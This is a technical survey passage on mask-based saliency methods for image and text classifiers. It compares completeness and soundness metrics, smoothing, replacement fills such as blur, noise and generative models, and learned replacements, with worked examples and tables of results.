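If a network responds to scattered pixels, it isn't obvious that a mask should hide them. Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022), in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, look for a reason to smooth masks that doesn't depend on what people recognise. They compare a saliency method to a proof system in logic, which is complete if it can prove every true statement and sound if it can't prove any false ones. Here, the statement is that the model gives label a to an image, the mask is the proof, and the model's probability f_a is the statement's degree of truth.

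To score a proof, they keep the top-ranked pixels in the mask for label a, turn the rest grey and record the probability of a. Averaging over every possible number of kept pixels gives g_a, the area under an insertion curve with a grey background. For constants α and β no greater than 1, a method is

- α-complete if g_a ≥ α·f_a
- β-sound if g_a ≤ f_a/β

The first condition fails if the mask can't justify a label that the model gives. The second fails if the mask makes a much stronger case for a label than the original image did. The corresponding scores are

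completeness = min( max(g_a, ε₁)/f_a, 1 )

soundness = min( max(f_a, ε₂)/g_a, 1 )

where ε₁ and ε₂ stop tiny probabilities from dominating. Gupta and colleagues take the worst score over the labels for each image, then average over images. An ordinary insertion test considers only the label the model predicts, so it can't detect unsound masks.

Such masks are easy to find, even with a TV penalty. Gupta and colleagues took a CIFAR-10 photograph of a bird to which the network gave a probability of at least 99% for "bird" and at most 0.001% for "frog". A mask learned for "frog" raised that class's probability to an average of 71%. The kept pixels all come from the photograph, but the positions of the grey pixels can also carry information. This problem recurs with masking networks.

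The floor ε₂ has a large effect on soundness in cases like this. The frog mask scores about 0.0014 with a floor of 0.001, but 0.14 with a floor of 0.1. Gupta and colleagues use both floors in different experiments, so soundness scores can't safely be compared between those experiments.

Gupta and colleagues' main illustration is a photograph of a desk with a computer on it. The model gives "desk" a probability of 0.67 and "desktop computer" 0.13. Gupta and colleagues compare their method under strong and weak TV penalties with a masking network that Phang, Park and Geras published in 2020.

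| | Strong TV | Weak TV | Phang, Park and Geras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of "desk" | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Average probability of "desktop computer" | 0.15 | 0.29 | about 0.08 |
| Worst completeness | 0.97 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Worst soundness | 0.89 | 0.44 | 1 |

Weak smoothing has the best completeness score, but its soundness is only 0.44 because its mask for "desktop computer" more than doubles the probability that the model gave that label on the full image. Phang, Park and Geras's mask has perfect soundness because both labels get lower probabilities with it than on the full image, but this reduces its completeness score.

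However, a mask can overstate a label without creating false evidence. Class probabilities add up to one, so hiding the desk should make "desktop computer" more likely. Suppose the model had only these two classes, with scores of 2 for the desk and 0.4 for the computer before softmax. The computer's probability would be 0.17 on the full image and 0.60 if the mask lowered the desk's score to 0. That mask would correctly show what supports "desktop computer", but comparing the two probabilities would give it a soundness of 0.28. Low soundness is therefore clearer evidence of a problem when a mask creates evidence for a frog from an image of a bird than when it isolates a second object that is in the image.

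### What smoothing gains and costs

Gupta and colleagues test their method on 1,000 images from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They fit a separate mask for each label and fill the hidden pixels from random training images, which gave better scores than filling them with grey. By default, they learn a 56 × 56 mask, enlarge it by a factor of four and use a TV weight of 0.01. The table also includes a random ranking of pixels and a blob in the centre of the image as controls, neither of which uses the model.

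| Mask | Completeness | Soundness | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Without upsampling | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| TV weight of 0.001 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Phang, Park and Geras | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Dabkowski and Gal | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Fong and Vedaldi | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
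| Centred blob | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Random ranking | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The default scores 0.02 and 0.03 lower on completeness than the two less smooth versions, but 0.26 and 0.19 higher on soundness. It also does slightly worse on insertion and deletion. Anyone tuning a method on those older tests would therefore choose less smoothing, since soundness is the only measure here that favors more.

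But smoothing doesn't guarantee soundness. Fong and Vedaldi's method uses both TV and a coarse mask and scores only 0.60, though Gupta and colleagues tested an adapted third-party implementation. The random ranking scores 0.69, higher than either of the less smooth versions, because it doesn't provide good evidence for any label. A soundness score therefore means little without the completeness score.

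Smoothing can lower completeness considerably, although Gupta and colleagues describe the loss as slight, which is fair for Imagenette. With a ResNet-18 classifier on the full ImageNet dataset, adding TV and upsampling raises soundness from 0.19 to 0.75 but lowers completeness from 0.97 to 0.71. On CIFAR-100, increasing the TV weight from 0 to 0.1 raises soundness from 0.28 to 0.75 but lowers completeness from 0.80 to 0.55. Both experiments cover only the model's two most probable labels and use the more lenient floor of 0.1.

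Phang, Park and Geras's network reaches a soundness of 0.84 by making one mask for the most probable label and returning it for every other label too, which Gupta and colleagues call "cheating". Because the network never makes a mask to support an unlikely label, its masks rarely support one. When Gupta and colleagues did the same with their own masks, soundness rose sharply and completeness didn't fall.

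To expose this, they also measure completeness on the incorrect labels that the model gives a probability of at least 0.01. Methods that reuse one mask across labels do badly on this measure. For photographs that contain both elephants and zebras, Phang, Park and Geras's network returns the same mask for both labels, covering both animals, while Gupta and colleagues' method produces a separate mask for each.

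The centred blob is the same for every image, label and model, yet it equals the default on insertion and beats Fong and Vedaldi's method on both completeness and soundness. Gupta and colleagues suspected that it did well because photographers usually put the subject in the middle, so they tested it on a random corner of each photograph, enlarged to full size. The blob's completeness fell from 0.64 to 0.50 and its soundness from 0.71 to 0.54, while their own method's completeness fell from 0.84 to 0.76 and its soundness stayed at 0.84. A smooth mask can therefore score respectably just by covering the place where objects usually are, which makes a blob a useful control in such comparisons.

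### Why intervals help a linear classifier

Gupta and colleagues also prove that smoothness can improve soundness when the inputs aren't images at all. Their classifier gives the label +1 or −1 according to the sign of w·x, where w is a list of d weights. Both w and x have length 1, and no single coordinate is much larger than is typical. Replaced inputs are 0, so a kept set S justifies a label a if

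a·Σ_{i∈S} w_i·x_i > 0

Let y be the label the model gives, with y(w·x) ≥ γ for some margin γ > 0. Without further constraints, one can usually justify either label by choosing the inputs that favour it, as in the ship and cat example.

Gupta and colleagues shuffle the inputs at random and then allow only intervals, meaning unbroken runs of inputs. An interval has a TV of at most 2. For any small δ, each of the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

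- some interval with a length of order (1/γ²)·log(1/δ) justifies y
- no interval with a length of order (1/γ²)·log(d/δ) justifies −y

The proof works because shuffling turns each interval into a random sample of the inputs. On average, the inputs favour y, so the chance that a sample of L inputs favours −y is at most e^(−cγ²L) for some constant c. There are at most d intervals of length L, so the chance that any of them favours −y is at most d·e^(−cγ²L), which is small when L is large enough.

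In the ship example, 55% of the pixels favour "ship" and 45% favour "cat", so γ = 0.1. For δ = 0.01, a standard bound on random samples gives a length of about 920 pixels for the first result and 3,100 for the second. After shuffling, there is therefore at least a 99% chance that every run of 3,100 pixels supports "ship", even though a free mask could choose 3,100 pixels that all favour "cat".

The argument depends on how few masks the method may choose from, not on their smoothness, so any d random sets fixed before seeing the image would work as well as the intervals. The result also doesn't guarantee anything about location. Almost every sufficiently long interval supports "ship", so the choice of one over another does not show which pixels matter more. The mask would be complete and sound in this sense but would leave out about 94% of the pixels, many of which contributed just as much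 as the ones it shows.

Real photographs are not shuffled, and a compact region can support a different label, as the computer on the desk does. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem that smoothing helps with images. Together, they justify smoothing without relying on human taste, which earlier work did not do. But this justification only covers whether a method can produce masks that support labels the model rejects. The mask for the accepted label may still omit evidence, because a penalty that rules out scattered patterns also excludes any scattered evidence the model uses.

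### Fine detail, thin lines and texture

Smooth masks can break up thin structures, such as the blood vessels in retinal photographs. Doctors diagnose retinopathy of prematurity, an eye disease of premature babies, partly from how wide and twisted these vessels are. *SSplain* compares explanations of a classifier for this disease. On a sample image, the smooth masks of Fong and colleagues' extremal perturbation method select some of the wide vessels but break them into disconnected pieces. *SSplain* attributes this to smoothing that ignores the layout of the vessels.

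Its own method allows non-zero mask values only on vessel pixels and includes TV in the optimisation. Plain TV still penalises the sides of each vessel, but its weight is only 0.00001. The resulting regions are continuous and tend to be wider and more twisted than those from other methods. This agrees with what doctors look for, so the masks are plausible, but it is weaker evidence that they match what the classifier uses.

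When useful and irrelevant patterns overlap, a smooth pixel mask can only keep or hide the whole area, as Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022) point out in *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*. Their method, ShearletX, describes the image as a sum of shearlets, small elongated ripples that each have a position, size and direction. It masks the strength of each shearlet instead of each pixel, so it can keep a thin edge and remove a texture that crosses the same pixels.

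ShearletX has no smoothness penalty. It minimises

λ₁‖m‖₁ + λ₂‖x_m‖₁ − E_η[f_c]

where m is the mask on the shearlets, x_m is the image built from the shearlets it keeps, and f_c is the class probability after noise replaces the rest. The second term removes blurry areas that the classifier doesn't need. For a 256 × 256 image, the mask has about 3.2 million values, far more than one per pixel, so it might seem even more prone to artefacts.

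Kolek and colleagues argue that masking an image's shearlets instead of its pixels prevents the mask from creating false edges. They prove this for idealised continuous images. Where an image is smooth, the strengths of its shearlets shrink extremely fast as the shearlets get smaller, while at an edge they shrink slowly. Multiplying these strengths by mask values between 0 and 1 can't make them shrink more slowly, so it can't create an edge where there was none. With a pixel mask, a jump in the mask directly produces a jump in the image.

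To test this on real images, they count the edges that appear in the masked image but not in the original, and divide by the number of edges in the original. They call this ratio the hallucination score. On 500 ImageNet photographs, pixel masks without smoothing score extremely high. On a photograph of a barn, one such mask creates an artificial barn. Fong and colleagues' smooth masks create almost no new edges. ShearletX creates somewhat more on average, but far fewer than the unsmoothed masks, and few are visible at its typical scores.

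ShearletX also keeps more of the class probability relative to the amount of image information it retains. This holds for three measures of information and supports the claim that smooth masks include a lot of irrelevant detail. One of those measures, the sum of the pixel values, is very close to a quantity that ShearletX minimises, so its advantage there is less surprising. The method is slow, taking 54 seconds per image in one comparison, against 12 for a smooth mask.

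ShearletX's examples are informative where a smooth mask gives only a rough location. For a photograph of a child playing a harp, ShearletX keeps the harp without the child, which shows that the harp alone is sufficient for the classification, though not that the child had no effect on it. In a photograph that a classifier mistook for a crab, ShearletX brings out a crab-like shape from some clothes hangers. The classifier may well have responded to this shape, but a mask can also create a new shape by removing parts of existing edges. Applying Gupta and colleagues' standard would mean testing whether ShearletX could also find a crab in photographs that the classifier does not label as crabs. Kolek and colleagues' two scores, for new edges and for retained information, don't test that.

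*A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) allows for both compact and widespread evidence, although it estimates the effects of regions from random masks instead of optimising a single mask. It divides an image into a 16 × 16 grid of patches and fits a sparse model to the classifier's scores on about a thousand masked versions. The model can use individual patches or Haar coefficients, which describe differences between larger blocks of patches, so it can represent an effect spread across many neighbouring patches with only a few terms. But the grid is coarse. In a billion-pixel image, each patch contains about four million pixels, so the map can't separate a small detail from the rest of its patch.

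## What is put in place of the masked input

Masking part of an input always means replacing it with something else. In a linear model that sums w_i·x_i, replacing x_i with η_i changes the output by w_i(η_i − x_i), so the effect depends on the difference between the original value and its replacement. Neural networks respond less predictably, but their masks also reflect both the evidence removed from a region and the evidence added by the replacement.

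### Constant colours and introduced evidence

The simplest replacement is a constant colour, such as black, grey or the average colour of the training images. It removes everything in the hidden region, including texture and shading, and adds a flat patch, often with a sharp edge. A preservation mask shows which parts of the image the model needs to reach its output when the rest is that colour.

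The fill colour can itself be evidence for a class. Dabkowski and Gal give the example of a green fill, which a classifier may mistake for grass, raising the probability of classes that often appear with grass, such as "giraffe". They call this introduced evidence and note that noise, blurring and even cropping can have the same side effect.

Evidence introduced by the fill distorts preservation and deletion masks in opposite directions. Suppose a classifier needs 4 units of evidence to output "giraffe", the animal provides 5, and a large green area of fill provides 1. A preservation mask has to keep only 3 units of the animal's evidence, because the fill provides the fourth. A deletion mask has to remove more than 2 units, when just over 1 would be enough with a neutral fill. If the fill counts against the class, preservation masks grow and deletion masks shrink.

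No replacement colour is reliably neutral. Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021), in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, note that even an input of all zeros can activate the image classifier ResNet-50, because its layers add constants. They made RISE maps, which average the results of many random masks, and filled the masked areas with black, grey, white, blur or the colour that becomes zero after preprocessing. In one photograph, a bird's left wing stood out with one replacement and its feet with another. On one image, changing the replacement also changed which of two saliency methods scored better.

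Brunke and colleagues left out images on which repeated runs disagreed, so random sampling is unlikely to explain these differences. But they show only selected examples, so it is unclear how often the fill matters this much.

Dabkowski and Gal draw a new replacement every time they apply a mask. Half the draws are heavily blurred copies of the image, and the rest are a random colour with added Gaussian noise. The random colour is still occasionally green, but a mask that works only with green does badly on average. They report that this greatly improved their masks, because the masking network could no longer adapt to one kind of fill.

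### Blur and noise

Blurring removes fine detail but keeps the broad layout and colours, and it adds few sharp edges. The mask therefore shows where the model relies on detail. If the classifier still predicts "seashore" from a blurred sea, a preservation mask can leave out the sea even though the classifier uses it. Dabkowski and Gal warn about this problem with images of seashores and mountains.

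Stronger blurring removes more information, but not necessarily all of it. Brunke and colleagues found that blurs with a standard deviation of 3 or 5 pixels, which earlier work had used, can leave the class probability well above zero, while 10 pixels brings it close to zero. However, Jain, Salman and colleagues could still roughly identify the subject of images blurred by 10 pixels (*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, 2022). Even if a completely blurred image gets a low class probability, a blurred patch may still be informative when its surroundings are sharp.

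Gaussian noise drawn independently for each pixel removes both detail and layout, but it adds a fine grain that natural photographs rarely have. Averaging a 7 × 7 block of this noise cuts its standard deviation to a seventh, so features that respond to large areas react much as they would to a flat colour, while filters for fine edges can react strongly. The mask shows what the model needs when the rest of the picture is noise, and it may partly reflect how the first layers process that noise.

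Some methods match the noise to the mean and standard deviation of the image, as *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* does. This removes the arrangement of the pixels but keeps the overall brightness and contrast. If the method matches each colour channel separately, it also keeps the colour cast, so a seascape gets bluish noise. The mask then does not show what the model infers from these properties.

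Matching also changes what intermediate mask values do. Suppose a region and its independent noise have the same mean and the same standard deviation s. Mixing them with a mask value m gives a standard deviation of

s·√(m² + (1 − m)²)

At m = 0.5, the standard deviation is 71% of s, whereas mixing with a constant colour leaves 50%. A half-masked region therefore has more contrast when noise is used, but half of its variance comes from that noise.

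### Other training inputs

Another approach fills the hidden region with the same region of a randomly chosen training image. This replaces the original content with real objects and textures, often from another class, so the mask has to show enough evidence from the original image to outweigh the evidence from the inserted one.

Gupta and colleagues used this fill to train their default masks on Imagenette. Those masks scored 0.84 on both completeness and soundness, while masks trained with grey fill scored 0.64 on completeness and 0.76 on soundness. Both sets were scored with grey fill, which should have favoured the masks trained with it, so the default masks' advantage isn't just a result of using the same fill in training and scoring.

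The loss is probably part of the reason. It averages −log p over many random background images, so a mask must work with nearly all of them to get a low loss. A mask that gives p = 0.9 with half of the backgrounds and p = 0.1 with the other half has an average loss of 1.2, the same as a mask that always gives p = 0.3.

Random replacements can also make the mask keep redundant evidence that it could drop if the replacement were blank. De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, trained a small network to decide whether a sequence contains more of one digit than another, such as more 8s than 1s. An exact search for the smallest set of digits that preserved the answer always returned a single digit. One 8 is enough once the other digits are removed, even though the network had to count all the 8s and 1s in the full sequence.

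Suppose random digits replace the hidden digits in a sequence of ten, and the network counts perfectly. If the mask keeps one 8, the answer stays the same in 66% of draws. Keeping two raises this to 89%, and keeping four to 99.9%. A search that required the same answer in 99% of draws would have to show several 8s. It still wouldn't show the 1s, because keeping them makes the answer more likely to change.

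Replacing masked input with random training images has a weakness when there are few classes. In a balanced dataset, a random image belongs to the class being explained 10% of the time if there are ten classes, but 50% of the time if there are two. Images from that class add their own evidence for it, so the mask can keep less of the original input.

### When the model responds to the hole

All these fills create composite inputs unlike any in ordinary training data. A model's response to such an input may be poor evidence of how it handles ordinary ones. This is known as the out-of-distribution objection. Jain and colleagues call the resulting distortion missingness bias.

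Jain and colleagues compared two classifiers on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image and needs a complete picture, so they masked patches by painting them black. ViT-S is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and turns each into a token, so they could mask patches by dropping their tokens.

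When Jain and colleagues blacked out a random half of each image, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Its predictions already had little to do with the picture when only a quarter of the image was hidden, and many changed even when they blacked out the least salient patches first. ViT-S kept its original prediction until much more of the image was hidden, and when the prediction did change, it was usually to a related class.

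Filling the masked area with the average colour, one random colour per image or a random colour per pixel caused similar problems to filling it with black. Blur caused less bias, but it left information in the masked area.

A learned deletion mask can make a region look important because hiding that region creates a crossword-like grid. Jain and colleagues tested Fong and Vedaldi's method on ResNet-50 with a 14 × 14 mask and black fill. They found that blacking out the patches the masks ranked highest changed predictions no faster than blacking out random patches.

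They conclude that missingness bias makes the masks indistinguishable from random ones. But the test has the same bias as the masks, so either poor masks or a poor test could explain the result. The bias was weaker for very large patches, so the large smooth regions in Fong and Vedaldi's original work may be less affected than scattered squares.

Retraining ResNet-50 with half of the patches blacked out reduced the bias considerably, though the result is a different model from the original.

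Dropping a patch's token removes its content without adding any pixels, so there is no fill to choose, and the mask shows which patches are enough by themselves. ViT-S behaved much the same whether or not it had trained with missing patches, which is good evidence that the gaps don't disrupt it. ViT-S also did better than ResNet-50 when both had black patches, so part of the advantage comes from the architecture, but dropping tokens worked better still.

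Dropping tokens has two limits. The remaining tokens keep their position codes, so the model still receives information about which positions are missing. Also, a token is either present or absent, so gradient descent can't adjust it through intermediate mask values. Jain and colleagues therefore couldn't use token dropping with Fong and Vedaldi's method, although it could work with searches that remove whole inputs.

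### Filling the hole with a generative model

Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, keep composites natural by using a generative model to fill in the hidden region from its surroundings. Ideally this amounts to averaging the classifier's output over everything that could plausibly have been there:

p(c | kept part) = E[ p(c | kept part, fill) ], with the fill drawn from p(hidden part | kept part)

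Filling the masked region with a generator's output removes only the information that can't be inferred from the surroundings, and it adds plausible content. The mask then shows which regions carry information about the class that the generator can't supply from the rest of the picture.

Chang and colleagues' method, FIDO, learns a probability of keeping each pixel. At each step it samples a batch of on–off masks from these probabilities, fills in the masked pixels, and adjusts the probabilities to improve the objective. This takes about a minute per image. They use the preservation objective in most of their experiments because the deletion objective produced more artefacts. They suggest that the deletion objective is too easy to satisfy, since raising the predicted probability of any of ImageNet's other 999 classes lowers that of the class being explained.

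They compared six fills using ResNet on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. "Local" uses the average of nearby kept pixels, and the VAE and CA-GAN are neural networks trained to complete images. Localisation error is the share of images on which a box around the mask fails to match the box that people drew around the object. The saliency metric, which Dabkowski and Gal introduced, crops the image to the mask's box, enlarges the crop to full size and computes

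log(max(area, 0.05)) − log p

where area is the crop's share of the image and p is the class probability. Lower is better on both measures.

| Replacement in FIDO | Localisation error | Saliency metric |
|---|---|---|
| Average colour | 53.1% | 0.836 |
| Blur | 51.6% | 0.766 |
| Random colours | 50.8% | 0.728 |
| Local average | 46.7% | 0.543 |
| VAE | 50.2% | 0.433 |
| CA-GAN | 57.0% | −0.021 |

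CA-GAN has by far the best score on the saliency metric and the worst localisation. Chang and colleagues reasonably argue that its masks cover small informative regions, so they needn't match a box around the whole object. In one photograph of a fish, the mask included part of the surrounding net.

The saliency metric also gives the fairer comparison here, because cropping doesn't involve any of the six fills. But it favors compact masks, because a few stray pixels near the edge of the image enlarge the crop box and worsen the score, even if the rest of the mask is accurate.

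Chang and colleagues also tested the masks on 1,533 images by replacing pixels in order of importance and measuring how quickly the class score fell. Masks made with CA-GAN lowered the score with the fewest replacements, but CA-GAN also provided the fill for this test. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that this may favour their method, and note that the VAE and local average also beat the three simpler fills.

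A better fill was not enough by itself to match FIDO. When Chang and colleagues added CA-GAN to Fong and Vedaldi's optimisation, they had to choose a threshold below which a partly masked pixel counted as missing. On 1,000 images, the saliency metric (lower is better) ranged from 0.535 to 1.426 depending on that threshold. It was 1.097 for Fong and Vedaldi's method with blur and −0.092 for FIDO with CA-GAN.

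### How much the fill matters next to other choices

Phang, Park and Geras (2020), in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, tested generated fills as part of a broader comparison of design choices. They trained masking networks for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, varying one choice at a time and keeping the best option for the next comparison. In one set of experiments, the classifier stayed fixed. In another, it kept training on masked images, and the masking network was trained against a pool of 30 saved versions of the classifier.

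Their fills were blur and two image-completion networks, CA-GAN and DFNet. The default was to multiply the image by the mask, which sets hidden pixels to zero. The error again measures agreement with human boxes, but the method for drawing boxes differs from Chang and colleagues', so the figures aren't comparable with theirs.

| Replacement | Localisation error, fixed classifier | Saliency metric, fixed classifier | Localisation error, continually trained classifier |
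|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 36.1% | 0.04 | 33.2% |
| Blur | 36.2% | 0.08 | 34.2% |
| CA-GAN | 39.4% | 0.11 | 33.6% |
| DFNet | 39.6% | −0.03 | 38.7% |

None of the fills improved localisation, though DFNet improved the saliency metric. CA-GAN may have been at a disadvantage because its public version was trained only on rectangular holes. Phang and colleagues suggest that realistic fills help continually trained classifiers less because these classifiers learn to handle masked images.

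Other choices had larger effects. With a fixed classifier, the best single objective gave an error of 39.7%. Combining two objectives reduced this to 35.7%. One objective made the kept part support the class, and the other made the rest leave the classifier as uncertain as possible. Continual training reduced the error to 33.4%. The masking network also needed access to the classifier's later layers. With a fixed classifier, the error was 48.2% when the network received only the first of five blocks and 36.1% when it received only the last two.

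With continual training on ten examples per class, the error was only 0.7 percentage points higher than with the full training set and the same number of steps.

These results are useful for locating objects, but they don't settle which fill gives the most faithful masks. Phang and colleagues caution, for example, that continual training finds regions that could be useful to any of a range of classifiers, so it may be unsuitable for explaining a particular one. The saliency metric is also weak evidence, because a box covering the middle half of every image scored −0.09 in their experiments, better than any row of the table.

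### Natural fills can restore the evidence

A realistic fill reduces the risk that the model responds to an unnatural gap in the image, but it can put back what the mask removed. If a mask keeps the front half of a zebra, a good generator will probably draw the striped back half. The classifier then gives much the same output, so the mask leaves out the back half no matter how much the classifier relies on it.

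The earlier model that needs both inputs, σ(4(x₁ + x₂) − 6), shows how much the replacement can change the mask. Suppose both inputs are 1 in half of the training examples and both are 0 in the other half. The input to explain is (1, 1), and the preservation objective averages −log p over the possible fills. The best on–off mask for each replacement is as follows.

| Replacement | Keeps both inputs | Keeps one input |
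|---|---|---|
| Zero | λ below 2.0 | λ from 2.0 to 3.9 |
| Values from a random training example | λ below 1.0 | λ from 1.0 to 1.9 |
| Values from a perfect generator | never | λ up to 2.9 |

If the mask keeps one input, a perfect generator correctly fills in the other as 1, which restores the full output of 0.881. Keeping the second input would only add to the penalty. So no positive penalty produces a mask that shows both inputs, even though the model needs both.

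Chang and colleagues' measurements on real images fit this explanation. They replaced random pixels in 1,000 images and found that ResNet gave the correct class a higher probability with the VAE and CA-GAN than with simpler fills. They count this as a success because removing random pixels shouldn't remove the object. But part of the difference may come from evidence the generator restored, rather than from a more natural picture, and the measurement can't separate the two.

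They argue for generated fills on the grounds that a classifier's behaviour on unnatural inputs is ill-defined, so no explanation should depend on it. Jain and colleagues' results justify this concern. But a generated fill tests only what a region adds to the rest of the picture. Finding out which inputs the model computes from requires a fill that doesn't depend on the kept part. Using several such fills would also help show whether a result comes from one particular fill.

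Chang and colleagues expect their approach to improve as generators do. Better generators, including the diffusion models that have appeared since, should produce more natural composites. But they should also be better at predicting the hidden part from the visible part, which may worsen the problem of restored evidence.

### Replacements learned with the mask

A further option is to let training choose the replacement. De Cao and colleagues do this for text with DiffMask, a method that trains a masking network on the internal states of a language model. They object to multiplying word vectors by zero, because this assumes that the zero vector carries no information. Instead, every hidden word takes the value of a learned vector b:

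x̂_i = z_i·x_i + (1 − z_i)·b

where z_i is the mask value. Training minimises the number of kept words across the dataset, subject to a limit on how far the output may move from the original. This removes a word's identity, and what it adds depends on what b becomes. The mask shows which words the model needs when the most convenient shared filler takes the place of the others.

Because b is the same for every text, it can't hold the answer to a particular one. But it can hold a default answer. Suppose each word adds +1 or −1 to a sentiment score, and a mask must preserve a score of at least +2 for a positive review or at most −2 for a negative one. With a neutral b, every review needs two words. If the filler in a long review adds t in total, positive reviews need about 2 − t words and negative ones about 2 + t. When a share q of the reviews is positive, the average is

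q(2 − t) + (1 − q)(2 + t) = 2 − (2q − 1)t

for t between 0 and 2. If most reviews are positive, this average falls as t rises, so training favours a positive filler. With q = 0.8 and t = 2, positive reviews need no words at all, negative ones need four, and the average falls from 2 to 0.8. The empty masks would suggest that nothing in the positive reviews mattered.

On the digit-counting task, De Cao and colleagues compared DiffMask's scores for the network's internal states with the correct scores, which give equal weight to every occurrence of the two digits in question. The difference was 0.00, where 0 is a perfect match, compared with 0.27 for exact search. But the masking network may explain most of this close match, because it must use internal states that don't yet reveal which single digit would be enough to decide what to mask, so the result is weak evidence about the learned vector.

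In *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions*, Enguehard (2023) trains a network, NN(x), to produce a replacement from the whole input. He argues that blurs and local averages suit images better than time series, where relevant information may be far away in time. His example is a series with regular spikes and one larger spike at the end. Blurring a regular spike changes the series a lot, so that spike may look important. A learned replacement should instead put another regular spike there.

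That result is correct if the model ignores regular spikes. But if the model counts them, the replacement restores the evidence that the mask removed.

NN(x) can also carry the answer directly, because it has access to everything the mask hides. Enguehard recognises that the network could simply copy x, which would preserve the output with an empty mask. He therefore adds a penalty on the size of the replacement and minimises

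λ₁‖m‖₁ + λ₂‖NN(x)‖₁ + L( f(x), f(m·x + (1 − m)·NN(x)) )

with λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 in the experiments. This pushes the replacement towards zero, but it charges for size, and a small number can carry a lot of information. To pass on x_i exactly, the method can keep it at a cost of λ₁ or copy it into the replacement at a cost of λ₂|x_i|. With equal weights, copying is cheaper for any value between −1 and 1. An ideal optimiser would thus leave such an input out of the mask, however important it was, and show an equally important input with a value of 3.

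Enguehard tests the method on 1,000 artificial series with three features and 200 time steps. A hidden state determines whether the second or third feature sets the label at each step, so the correct explanation is known. His method has a precision score of 0.885 and a recall score of 0.781, compared with 0.711 and 0.763 for DynaMask, which learns masks with fixed replacements. Several methods that don't learn masks have higher precision but much lower recall.

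These results show that copying didn't ruin the masks on this dataset. They don't isolate the benefit of the learned replacement, because DynaMask also fixes the area of the mask while Enguehard penalises its size. Running the model on the replacement alone is a simple check for either kind of learned replacement. If the model gives a confident answer on an input made entirely of b, then b isn't neutral. If f(NN(x)) matches f(x) across many inputs, the replacement contains enough information for the model to produce its original answer.

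## Why a mask can ignore absent features at no cost

A replacement affects the composite input only where it differs from the original. Most entries in a bag of words are zero, because a document contains only a small part of the vocabulary. If the replacement is also zero, hiding one of those entries leaves the document unchanged. The output loss is then the same whether or not the mask keeps that word, even if adding the word would change the model's output.

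Grimm and colleagues noticed this in the study that introduced Latent Attention Networks, although they give it only one sentence.

### The Latent Attention Network experiments

The study starts from the premise that if a model makes little use of part of an input, noise can replace that part without changing the output much. A Latent Attention Network learns which parts noise can replace, while the explained model stays fixed. Its objective is the general one given at the start, without the smoothness term and with β·mean(m) as the size penalty.

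Grimm and colleagues use two main kinds of noise. Constant noise is a fixed default, such as a word count of zero, and bootstrapped noise copies values from a random training example. They expected bootstrapped noise to suit images especially well because it is copied from photographs, and very few possible pixel arrays look like photographs.

| Data | Masks | Replacement | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated MNIST (small handwritten digits in random positions) | masking network | random training images | 5 |
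| CIFAR-10 photographs | masking network | random training images | 5 or 7 |
| 20 Newsgroups messages | masking network | zero | 50 |
| CIFAR-10 and 20 Newsgroups | one mask fitted to each input | random training examples | 50 |

On CIFAR-10, the masks for photographs of the same class pick out the same features, such as birds' tail feathers and ships' hulls and masts. The masks for horses and deer both include the legs but differ around the head and antlers. Grimm and colleagues conclude that the classifier has learned a standard picture of each class, though a masking network can also produce such a template on its own. Hidden pixels take their values from another photograph, so they rarely keep their original colour.

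The text experiment uses 20 Newsgroups, a set of 18,821 messages from twenty online discussion groups on topics such as politics, space, religion and computer hardware. The classifier averages a learned vector for each word in a message and passes the result through two further layers. The masking network gives a value to every word in the vocabulary, including words that aren't in the message, and the study lists the 15 words with the highest values as the most important.

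Important words from other topics don't appear in these lists. A message about Macintosh computers, for example, doesn't have "jesus" among its top words. Grimm and colleagues were explaining this when they remarked that zero noise gave "more visually appealing attention-masks" without penalising the masking network for ignoring such words.

The masking network ignores absent words because its training objective does not penalize it for doing so, but this does not mean the classifier ignores them. The classifier may respond strongly to "jesus", and its low score for religion on a Macintosh message may depend on that word's absence.

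### Why the output loss doesn't change

Suppose the original value x_i equals the baseline c. The composite value is then

m_i·c + (1−m_i)·c = c

for every mask value m_i. The gradient shows the same thing. If x̃_i is the composite value of input i, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂m_i = (x_i − η_i) · ∂L/∂x̃_i

The second factor measures how strongly the output loss responds to input i, and it can be large. But the first factor is zero, so the product is zero. The size penalty is then the only term that depends on m_i, and it pushes m_i to 0 for any positive β.

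A deletion objective also keeps absent features out of the map. It penalises removing inputs, so m_i stays at 1 for an absent feature, and a map that displays 1−m is zero there. In images, a smoothness penalty can still raise or lower m_i to match its neighbours, but the resulting value doesn't show how the model uses that pixel.

### A worked example

Suppose a classifier distinguishes messages about Macintosh computers from messages about Christianity, and gives the first topic the probability

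p = σ(3·mac − 4·jesus)

where each word stands for its count. The message to explain contains "mac" once and doesn't contain "jesus", so p = σ(3) = 0.953. Assume that the mask keeps "mac".

With a zero baseline, the composite message doesn't contain "jesus" at any mask value, so p stays at 0.953. The size penalty then sets the mask value to 0, which marks "jesus" as irrelevant, even though adding the word once would lower p to σ(−1) = 0.269 and reverse the decision.

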